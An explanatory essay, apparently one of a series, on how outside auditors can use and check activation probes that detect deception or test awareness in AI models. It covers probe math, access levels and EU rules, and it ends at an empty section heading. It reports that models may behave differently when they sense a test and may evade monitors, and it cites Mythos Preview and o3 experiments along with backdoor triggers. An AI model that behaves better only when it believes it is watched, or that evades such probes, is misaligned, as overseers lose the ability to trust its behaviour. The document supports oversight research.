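# Auditor-Chosen and Developer-Chosen Probes in Audits of AI Model Internals

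## What a probe measures and what an audit asks of it

An activation probe is a small classifier that converts the numbers a neural network computes internally into a score for some property, such as whether a chatbot's reply is deceptive or whether the model is treating its input as a test. Developers of large language models build probes to monitor their own systems, and outside auditors increasingly want to use them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as a third party evaluating the company's systems and practices against relevant standards and verifying its safety and security claims. A probe can serve either purpose. The auditor can check a probe from the developer (a developer-supplied probe), or choose the data, layer and threshold itself and have the probe run on the developer's model (an auditor-supplied probe).

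Auditors look inside a model because one that recognises a test may behave better during it, possibly without writing anything that reveals this. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests frontier models for deception, concludes that outside evaluators should get access to internal activations by default wherever they have grounds to suspect such behaviour. Some experimental support for the value of that access comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, in which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a lie-detection audit on four large language models. They opened each model to the auditor one level at a time, starting with the reply text, then the word probabilities, then the hidden layers from the output inward. Access to the first hidden layer was crucial. More data and a bigger probe helped modestly, and on unfamiliar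 kinds of lie, opening further layers did not always help.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model common in probe research, has 80 layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this computation as a running sum. Each layer takes the list it receives and adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. It then adds the output of a second step, which works on each token separately. Attention lets a later token's activation carry information about the text before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found signs that the activation at the full stop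 of a simple factual sentence stores whether the sentence is true.

To connect such lists with a property, a researcher needs a contrast set, which consists of paired examples that differ in the property and, ideally, in nothing else. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built one for deception from 306 true facts. Both members of a pair contain the same unfinished statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", but the standing instruction tells the assistant to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. They collected activations only from the unfinished statement, because the instruction contains the label and including its activations would have made the task trivial. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used a simpler pair to study awareness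 of being tested. Both versions ask whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score by the formula

score = w·h + b

which means: multiply each number in h by the matching weight in w, add up the products, and add the constant b. The weight vector w is the probe direction. The bet behind the formula is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues consider this well supported for some concepts, with substantial counterexamples for others.

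The simplest way to compute w is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Two deceptive replies have the activations (3, 2, 1) and (5, 0, 3), and the honest replies paired with them have (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). The positive mean is (4, 1, 2) and the negative mean is (1, 1, 1), so w = (3, 0, 1). The middle number varies between pairs but is the same within each pair, so it drops out. A natural choice of b gives the point halfway between the two means a score of zero, so b = −9 here. The deceptive replies then score 1 and 9, and the honest ones score −6 and −4.

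A new reply has the activation (2, −3, 4), so its score is 3×2 + 0×(−3) + 1×4 − 9 = 1. The probe flags any case that scores above the threshold. It flags this reply at a threshold of 0 but not at a threshold of 2, where it would also miss one of the deceptive examples used to find the direction.

Logistic regression is the other common recipe, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses both as baselines for lie detection. It models the probability that the property is present as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. The resulting direction can differ from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark point out that when a plane can separate the two classes, logistic regression converges to the plane with the widest margin. For the four toy examples, that plane has w = (4, 1, 1) and b = −10.5, and the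 new reply scores −1.5. The two recipes therefore classify the reply differently, even with the same contrast set and the same threshold of 0.

Neither logistic regression nor difference of means is best for every task. Marks and Tegmark found that the two were similarly accurate at telling true statements from false ones, but that difference of means found directions with more influence on the model's output. Bajwa and Poesio used a smaller model and tested probes on data unlike the training data. In their tests, logistic regression was best at detecting deception, while difference of means was best at detecting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claim.

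A probe scores each token in a reply, and someone has to pool those scores into one score per transcript. If four tokens score −4, −3, 8 and −5, their mean is −1 and their maximum is 8, so at a threshold of 0 only the maximum raises an alarm. The better choice seems to depend on where the evidence is. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. Judging that usually takes the whole conversation, and the methods that used every token (the mean, or a learned weighting) performed better than the maximum and much better than the last token alone. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word. Averaging diluted the signal from that word, and reading only the last token worked best. Zhang, Yan and colleagues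 (2026), in *AgentDecept*, searched for misleading reports in long runs by AI agents and used the maximum.

### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a probe has scored 1,100 transcripts, and someone has established independently which of them have the property.

| Pooled score | Property present (100 transcripts) | Property absent (1,000 transcripts) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 40 | 10 |
| Between 0 and 3 | 40 | 40 |
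| Below 0 | 20 | 950 |

A probe's true positive rate (TPR) is the share it flags of the cases that have the property, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share it flags of the cases that don't. At a threshold of 0, the probe flags 80 of the 100 cases with the property, for a TPR of 80%, and 50 of the 1,000 cases without it, for an FPR of 5%. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the FPR to 1% but also lowers the TPR to 40%.

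AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The table gives 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. The positive case falls in the higher band in 77,600 of them, and the two share a band in 21,000, so the AUROC is (77,600 + 10,500) / 100,000, or about 0.88.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the probe misses most cases at any threshold strict enough to use. Zhang and colleagues' probe for falsification, meaning an explicit claim contradicted by the record of the agent's actions, reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 agent runs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained a falsification. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance,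 because the TPR counts whole runs and the FPR counts single turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 15% of runs of 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark.

### Whether, and how often

An auditor asks whether a stated property is present and how often. Goyal and colleagues phrase their question as "Is the model's reply a lie?" The property needs a careful definition, because researchers count different things as deceptive. Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive when it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome, regardless of the model's intent. In Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs, a true half-sentence counts as deceptive if the instruction above it asks for deception. A probe built for one of these definitions could fail on the other without being defective.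 Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single universal deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 for probes matched to each type of deception. They matched the probes with hindsight, so the larger figure is more of an upper limit than a prediction.

Published safety work already uses probes to estimate frequencies. In an analysis cited by Apollo Research, the AI company Anthropic studied its model Mythos Preview with probes built from contrasting prompts and a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic found unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. Nguyen and colleagues applied their probe to four existing sets of deception tests, and it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set. They had picked the threshold on one dataset and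 used it for all the others. Bajwa and Poesio warn that no threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. If they are right, those percentages are rough. The clear gap in scores between most of the deception tests and a control set of ordinary instructions is firmer evidence.

### Three claims behind a probe result

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers have taken good probe performance as evidence of different things, including the quality of a model's representations and how easily the information in them can be read. In an audit, it helps to separate three claims: that the information can be read from the activations, that the probe reads the intended concept, and that its alarms are reliable.

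Readability is the easiest to establish. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear boundary separates test from non-test contexts at some layers in all six open-weight models it examined. The probe has to succeed on examples kept out of training, because an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large a plane can almost always separate a few hundred training examples however one labels them. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

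Information can also be readable without affecting what the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into separate features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the model's answers far more often than deleting features that mattered only to the probe. A probe can still be useful to an auditor who only wants to detect something. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A probe built from generic yes-or-no pairs, which contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour, identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. But they consider it inappropriate to judge a model's alignment or safety from probe results, and that seems right, because a probe can supply only one piece of evidence for such a judgement.

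It is harder to show that the probe detects the intended concept and not a confounder, another feature that correlates with the concept in the training data. Marks and Tegmark found that among sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence. When the sentences include the word "not", the correlation is −0.63. A probe trained only on the sentences without "not" might be detecting probable text instead of truth, and testing it on more of those sentences would not reveal this.

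Probes for test awareness have the same problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) presents evidence from Llama-3.1-8B that such probes may respond to the layout of benchmark questions. Nguyen and colleagues had compared their probe with two simple baselines, and it reached an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. But they also noticed that the prompts it classified as tests tended to have more structure and formatting, which those baselines would only partly capture. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio's best probes scored 1.000 on held-out examples from the training design. The best score was 0.992 on new scenarios where, as in training, only the context made an answer deceptive, and 0.706 where the answer itself was the lie.

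An auditor can rely on a probe's alarms only if its TPR and FPR were measured on transcripts like those in the audit. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at an FPR of 1%, a detection rate they consider too low for a probe used as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when the property is rare. If an auditor applies the probe from the table, with its threshold at 0, to 10,000 transcripts of which 100 are deceptive, it flags 80 of those and 495 honest ones. Only about one alarm in seven is genuine, and an auditor who takes the flagged share as the rate of deception will report 5.75% when the true rate is 1%. Subtracting the FPR from the flagged share and dividing by TPR minus FPR corrects this, giving (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01. The correction depends on accurate rates.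 If the auditor had measured the FPR as 6% when it was really 5%, the estimate would be below zero.

The developer or the auditor has to choose the layer, the pooling, the constant b, the threshold, the contrast set that determines w, and the transcripts used to measure the TPR and FPR. If the developer chooses, the auditor receives a finished probe and has to work out how far to trust it. If the auditor chooses, the probe has to run on weights that the auditor may never see, for instance inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The question is what changes for each of the three claims when the auditor, rather than the developer, chooses w, b and the data behind them.

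## The choices behind a probe score and who makes them today

Eleven choices stand behind a reported probe score. In roughly the order in which a team makes them, they are:

1. the definition of the concept
2. the contrast set that represents it
3. the layer
4. the token positions that the probe reads
5. the pooling rule
6. the training method
7. the threshold
8. the cases scored, including any that the team filters out, and the unit it counts them in
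9. the version of the model
10. who runs the code
11. what the team publishes

The first seven choices determine which transcripts the probe would flag, and the cases and the model version determine what those flags are evidence about. Who runs the code and what the team publishes should not affect an honestly produced score, but they largely determine whether an outsider has reason to believe it.

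Controlling a single choice can be enough to change the result. Suppose a probe flags 130 of 1,100 transcripts, or 11.8%. If the developer discards 60 of the flagged transcripts as unrealistic before anyone counts, the share falls to 6.7% (70 of 1,040), even though the probe and the threshold have not changed.

The table compares audits in which the developer makes every choice, audits in which the auditor makes every choice and runs the probe remotely, and audits in which the two divide the choices. The last column shows one of many possible divisions.

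| Choice | Developer makes all | Auditor makes all, runs remotely | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept definition | Developer | Auditor | Auditor |
| Contrast set | Developer | Auditor | Auditor |
| Layer | Developer | Auditor | Developer, before seeing any results |
| Token positions | Developer | Auditor | Developer, before seeing any results |
| Pooling | Developer | Auditor | Auditor |
| Training method | Developer | Auditor | Developer, using its existing software |
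| Threshold | Developer | Auditor | Auditor, on its own negative cases |
| Cases scored | Developer | Auditor | Auditor, plus real usage data from the developer |
| Model version | Developer | Auditor names it, developer loads it | Auditor names it, developer loads it |
| Who runs the code | Developer | Auditor, on machines it does not own | Developer |
| What is published | Developer | Auditor, within agreed limits on what may leave | Auditor, after the developer checks for trade secrets |

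Even an auditor that makes all the choices depends on the developer. It can name the model version it wants to test, but it never has the weights, so it needs a way to confirm that the developer loaded the right ones. It also needs to know how many layers the model has and how the developer formats a conversation, details the developer may consider secret. The division in the last column leaves the developer the choices that require such knowledge and gives the auditor the choices that determine what a score means. An auditor that receives a finished probe and chooses only the cases and the threshold is in a much weaker position.

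### Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the developer, made every choice in the analysis of Mythos Preview that Apollo Research cites. It describes the work in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Anthropic calls awareness of being tested "verbalized" when the model's reply or written reasoning explicitly mentions an evaluation, and "latent" when methods that read the model's internals suggest that the model thinks it is in one. Latent awareness that the model does not mention is "unverbalized". Under these definitions, the amount of latent awareness depends on the tool used to detect it, and Anthropic used two.

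One tool was a difference-of-means probe. Anthropic generated pairs of prompts in which the positive example openly framed the situation as a test, with wording such as "this is a test", and the negative example described the same situation without that framing. The other was an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had trained to describe the content of a single token's activation in ordinary language. Anthropic applied it to the colon after "Assistant", which opens each of the model's turns and where the model often stores information about its coming reply. Anthropic then had the descriptions graded for signs that the model took the conversation to be an evaluation.

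The 6.5% rate of unverbalized awareness is the share of turns in Anthropic's automated behavioural audits where only the verbalizer found awareness. Only the model's own text showed it in 0.8% of turns, and both did in another 0.3%. Apollo Research credits the 6.5% to the probe and the verbalizer together, but Anthropic gives no rate for the probe, which it found "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The 6.5% is based on a grader's reading of text that a second model wrote about an activation, and Anthropic warns that verbalizers can make up details.

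Anthropic used the probe to corroborate individual transcripts, and presents four that the verbalizer flagged and that also had probe scores in the top 5%. In one, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on a darknet marketplace and refused to help a user buy highly enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's output included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

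The contrast set may partly explain why the probe was noisy. Its positive examples contained open announcements of the test, but Anthropic had used a language model to remove audit scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. The probe therefore had to detect awareness in conversations without the kind of announcements it was trained on.

For this probe, Anthropic discloses the concept's definition, how the two kinds of prompt differ, the training method and the top-5% cut. It does not disclose the layer, the token positions, the pooling rule, the size of the contrast set or the weights. A reader could build a similar probe from the description but could not reproduce this one, even with full access to the model.

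Anthropic discloses more about a separate system that it used to monitor the model's training. This system used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate components. Anthropic states the layer (about two thirds of the way through the model), the pooling rule (the maximum over a transcript) and the threshold (the 99th percentile on a calibration set). It also explains that it began with a list of concepts chosen in advance and later added features it had noticed while studying transcripts. This helps an auditor, because a feature chosen after someone has seen it fire is weaker evidence than one chosen before.

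### How the unit and the controls change the figure

The 6.5% is a share of turns, and other units give much larger numbers. Anthropic also found unverbalized awareness in 28.7% of conversation branches, each of which the model sees as a separate conversation. Most complete investigations contained some latent awareness, although Anthropic notes that some ended with "debrief" conversations that discussed evaluation more openly. Anthropic could not confidently classify another 9.4% of turns, which is more than the 7.6% that showed awareness of any kind, and counting them all as aware would raise the total to 17%.

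As a control, Anthropic ran the same analysis on 465 transcripts from its own staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Of about 2,700 turns, seven showed latent awareness, or roughly 0.3%. This low rate is the closest the analysis comes to a false positive rate, but Anthropic cautions that false detections could be more common in high-stakes conversations, which make up many of its audits. It doesn't report a true positive rate, which would be hard to measure because nobody has an independent record of when the model was aware.

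Without knowing the verbalizer's false positive rate (FPR) and the share of aware turns it catches, we can't tell whether the true frequency of awareness is well above or below the reported one. The verbalizer detected awareness in 6.8% of audit turns, including those where the model also mentioned it. If the FPR is 0.3% but the verbalizer catches only half of the aware turns, the true rate is about 13%. If it catches all of them but has an FPR of 3% in tense conversations, the true rate is about 4%.

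The model version is also uncertain. Anthropic analyzed the internals of various early versions of Mythos Preview and says the results may not fully represent the final one. This is understandable when a company studies a model while still training it, but an auditor asked to vouch for the released model would need to repeat the measurement on the released weights.

### What outside evaluators can reach

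There appears to be no public record of an outside auditor running its own probes on a proprietary frontier model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reported that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access (full access to a model's internals) on closed models. The paper relied on public information, so confidential work may exist. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most third-party evaluators have only black-box access, so they can send prompts and read outputs but cannot inspect activations.

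Government evaluators have more access than the public, though not necessarily to activations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for in-depth access that included "non-public tooling and safeguard details", but it does not mention activations. It also receives recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

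Two projects come close to having outside auditors build their own probes for a closed model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside organisations ran private test prompts on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. Nguyen and colleagues, some of them from Apollo Research, did build their own probes, but on the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels:

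- At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can query the model, read its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and test versions without safety training.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model samples its words, the probabilities of output tokens and the responses of safety filters.
- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, the signals that developers use to adjust weights in training.

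It is not entirely clear which access level would let an auditor run a probe. In their overview of access methods, Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box access, the intermediate category, which corresponds to AL2, but their list for AL2 omits activations. A later report that borrows the three levels puts "partial access of selected activations" at AL2. An auditor negotiating for AL2 would do well to ask for activations explicitly. For a difference-of-means probe, the auditor needs nothing else from AL3, because the probe only requires reading activations, without computing gradients or changing the model.

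The levels also cover information and time. At AL2, a developer gives evaluators a detailed description of the methods behind its reported results, and at AL3 it shares its full internal evaluation reports. These documents may be more useful than deeper model access to an auditor checking a developer-supplied probe, since they could include the layer, token positions and pooling rule that Anthropic left out of its system card.

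An auditor who wants to build a probe mainly needs time. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. They note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. An auditor probably could not write a contrast set, train a probe and set its threshold in that time without having done most of the work beforehand on an open-weight model. Short deadlines therefore favour the developer's probe even when the developer is willing to share activations.

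### Why developers restrict access

Developers' main worries are that outsiders could leak trade secrets, reverse-engineer the model or tamper with it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set these out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the report, which drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. As an example of the risk of sharing a model with outsiders, it cites Meta's distribution of LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

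Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of different kinds of access as low, medium or high. They rate read access to a model's internals as high risk for model theft and accidental exposure. Write access, which includes changing activations as well as weights, carries the highest risk overall because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. They describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

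The rating for read access is a weaker argument against probes than it appears, because Hurel and colleagues put reading activations and reading weights in the same category, and the route to theft they list is copying the weights directly. A probe needs only activations, and its code can run where the weights already are and return only scores.

Raw activations are more sensitive than scores. The length of a single activation reveals the model's width, an architectural detail that companies try to protect. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with both activations and gradients might recover some of the model's parameters. These are good reasons not to let an auditor export activations, but much weaker reasons not to run approved code in an enclave or a sandbox (a restricted environment on the developer's own systems). Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend enclaves and environments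 that block exports, along with logged sessions and access that expires automatically.

Charnock and colleagues also mention drawbacks of outside access that have little to do with theft. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a developer's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. Audits are largely meant to find such behaviour, so reputational risk is a poor reason to withhold access. But outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer that refuses access on security grounds is really worried about security.

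### What Apollo Research and AVERI asked for

In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked companies and governments for a minimum standard of access for outside evaluators, steerable endpoints, and parity between outside evaluators and a company's own. The minimum standard would include intermediate activations, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safety measures.

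A steerable endpoint is an interface that lets an evaluator run the model while suppressing or strengthening an internal direction. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview. It used paired prompts to derive three directions, which concerned tests, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. It then suppressed each one while the model went through automated audits. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly as cooperation with human misuse, while random directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Apollo Research found a similar pattern with OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's written reasoning. When Apollo removed the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Neither experiment is possible with ordinary black-box access.

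Steering counts as write access in Hurel and colleagues' scheme, so developers may resist it more than they resist probes. But the most serious harms in that category come from lasting changes to the model, and an endpoint that only suppresses a fixed direction during a test doesn't change the weights.

Under parity, outside evaluators would get access functionally equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. This rule is attractive because a company could hardly call activations too dangerous for evaluation after relying on them in its own system card. But it would require little of a company that never looks inside its models, which is presumably why it is paired with a request for a minimum standard.

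None of the three requests settles who chooses the contrast set, the layer or the threshold. A developer could satisfy much of them by letting the auditor run the developer's own probes and steering directions. An auditor with access to activations could supply its own probe, but would still have to negotiate for control over the choices. Apollo Research also has a stake in this because it carries out pre-release evaluations for the companies concerned.

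### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving outside evaluators a right to access activations. Under Appendix 3.4 of the English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign must give their model evaluation teams adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Logits are the raw scores that are converted into the model's word probabilities. The companies must also weigh the security risks of this access and take suitable precautions.

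Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have independent external evaluators evaluate the model unless it is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or an early search finds nobody qualified. Companies must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". Appendix 3.5 therefore covers activations only through this cross-reference, which readers interpret differently. In *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute takes it to mean that external evaluators will receive access to activations. Apollo Research describes the list in Appendix 3.4 as applying to in-house evaluators and wants governments to clarify what external evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues consider full access to activations to be beyond the current state of the art under the Code.

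The cross-reference seems to support the Future of Life Institute's reading, since the list it points to includes activations. But a company could still use the words "as appropriate" to argue that a particular evaluation does not need them. A company can also decline to sign the Code, which is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The same overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement, which can include requests for access to models.

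Under Appendix 3.5, companies also may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. If an auditor uses its own probe, its contrast set would reach the model as inputs, so a company that has signed should not keep or study it. It is less clear whether activations and probe scores count as outputs.

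## Checking a probe that the developer supplies

An auditor can check a finished probe only to the extent that the developer gives access to it. The developer can first disclose the reported scores, then the probe's weights and layer, then the training data and a record of rejected probes, and then the calibration set, which contains the negative cases it held out from training and used to set the threshold. Finally, it can let the auditor submit its own cases. Most of these checks require the model's activations. If the developer won't export them, it can run the auditor's test code and return the results, but the auditor then has to trust that the developer ran the code faithfully.

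### The reported scores

If the developer says only that its probe flagged 6% of transcripts, the auditor has nothing to check. If the developer gives a score and an independent label for every transcript, the auditor can recompute the TPR, FPR and AUROC and estimate their uncertainty. For example, a probe that caught 8 of 40 known cases has a measured TPR of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. The auditor still can't tell whether the scores came from the probe, what the probe responds to, or whether the developer left cases out.

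### The weights and the layer

An auditor who has the probe's weight vector, constant, layer and pooling rule can recompute its scores from activations and catch mistakes. The auditor can also draw perhaps 1,000 random weight vectors at the same layer, score the same cases with each, and see where the supplied probe's AUROC falls in the resulting range. If many random vectors do as well, the test cases are so easy to separate that a high AUROC is not evidence for the supplied probe.

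In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) changed a year in short biographies and had the model Qwen2.5-7B split them into single claims. The model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes restored the one from its memory. A probe built from a different dataset of conflicts between text and memory separated 108 restored years from 62 copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. But the middle 95% of random directions at that layer had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at the last layer, and only under two of the three ways of drawing them.

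Nguyen and colleagues also compared their test-awareness probe with random directions, which had an average AUROC of 0.517. Without the spread, this average is weak evidence that random directions separate the cases poorly. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so random directions average about 0.5 even when most of them separate the cases well in one direction or the other.

Comparing a probe with random directions cannot reveal a confounder. If the layout of benchmark questions correlates with the label in the test cases, a probe that detects layout will outperform random directions as easily as one that detects test awareness.

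### The training data and the rejected probes

An auditor that has the training data can refit the probe by the developer's stated recipe and compare the two directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It can mislead, because it gives equal weight to every number in the activation, including numbers that barely vary. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, but their scores correlate at 0.96. The covariance-weighted cosine measures that correlation:

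cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, used this measure to predict how well a probe would work on unfamiliar data by comparing it with a reference probe trained on that data. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while the plain cosine explained as little as 6%. The weighted cosine was less predictive with difference-of-means probes as the reference, where the share fell to 79%.

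*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) reports a weighted cosine of 0.989 across five refits of an image detector, which gives auditors a benchmark for their own refit. A difference-of-means refit on identical data should score even closer to 1, since the method involves no randomness. A much lower cosine suggests that the developer used other data, another recipe or an undisclosed step. It doesn't prove that the two probes detect different things, because different directions can have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues cite the discovery of more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions that all made a model write code.

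Refitting a probe does not reveal faults in the training data, because the new probe inherits them. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted probes for chemical properties 100 times on resampled data and got almost the same directions, but cautions that this stability is not evidence against confounders.

The shuffled-label test, a variant of Barez and colleagues' control task, checks whether the probe learned anything from the labels. The auditor retrains the probe on shuffled labels and scores it against the true labels of the test cases. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes that predicted whether a model's medical answers were correct had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer for one model reached 0.622. Choosing the best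 layer can raise the score even with shuffled labels, so a fair comparison requires repeating the developer's whole search for each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026) does this by choosing the best layer again each time.

One reason to ask for the record of rejected probes is that picking the best of many inflates the result, and the auditor can't repeat a search it doesn't know about. However, the auditor can't tell from the probe alone whether the record is complete. The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. As *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, the smallest possible p-value with 20 shuffles is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 999 shuffles, it is 0.001.

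Shuffling destroys the labels' link to any confounder as well as to correctness, so the shuffles in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* are not enough to support its conclusion that the probe reads correctness rather than spurious structure. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) more carefully treats the test as evidence of dependence on labels that does not rule out leakage or confounding.

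To find leakage between training and test data, the auditor has to look at how the developer divided the examples. Yen at first split the examples in contrast pairs at random, so one member of a pair could land in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. At one layer, test accuracy was 24%, and it rose to 56% once Yen kept pairs together. An auditor who saw only the first figure might have rejected that layer for the wrong reason.

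A classifier that sees only the text is a better guard against confounders. A common version weights each word by how often it appears in a text and how rare it is elsewhere, then fits a logistic regression to the same labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) ran both this test and the shuffled-label test on a probe for emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
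| Text-only classifier | 54.6% |
| Probe | 63.6% |

The probe beats a shuffled-label baseline by 53 percentage points but a text classifier by only nine. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

The margin by which probes beat text-only baselines varies widely. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the sycophancy probe on Gemma, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for which capabilities a user's request called for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and text classifiers about 62%. The margin can also depend on when the probe reads the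 model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene beat the text baseline only modestly before the model had reasoned, but substantially afterwards.

A probe that only matches a word counter can still be a usable detector, but looking inside the model adds little. A tie is more worrying in an audit for deception, because a deceptive model can choose words that avoid detection. A probe that beats a word counter may still depend on meaning or layout visible in the text, so the auditor should also compare it with a capable language model that reads the transcripts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of such comparisons as mixed.

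### The calibration data

An auditor that has the calibration set can reproduce the threshold and check that none of the set was used in training. These checks matter even for a probe that ranks cases reliably, because its accuracy also depends on the threshold. *FOCUS* (2026) refitted probes on 16 medical-imaging models, using ten resampled training sets for each. Changes in average AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, but accuracy was less stable for two of the models.

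The auditor should also read the highest-scoring calibration cases, in case some are mislabeled. If ten of 1,000 supposedly honest transcripts are really deceptive and have the ten highest scores, a threshold set to flag 1% will flag exactly those ten. That threshold will be so high that the probe may miss most ordinary deception. The auditor can tell from reading the calibration set whether its transcripts resemble those in the audit only if they know what the model's real use looks like.

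### The auditor's own cases

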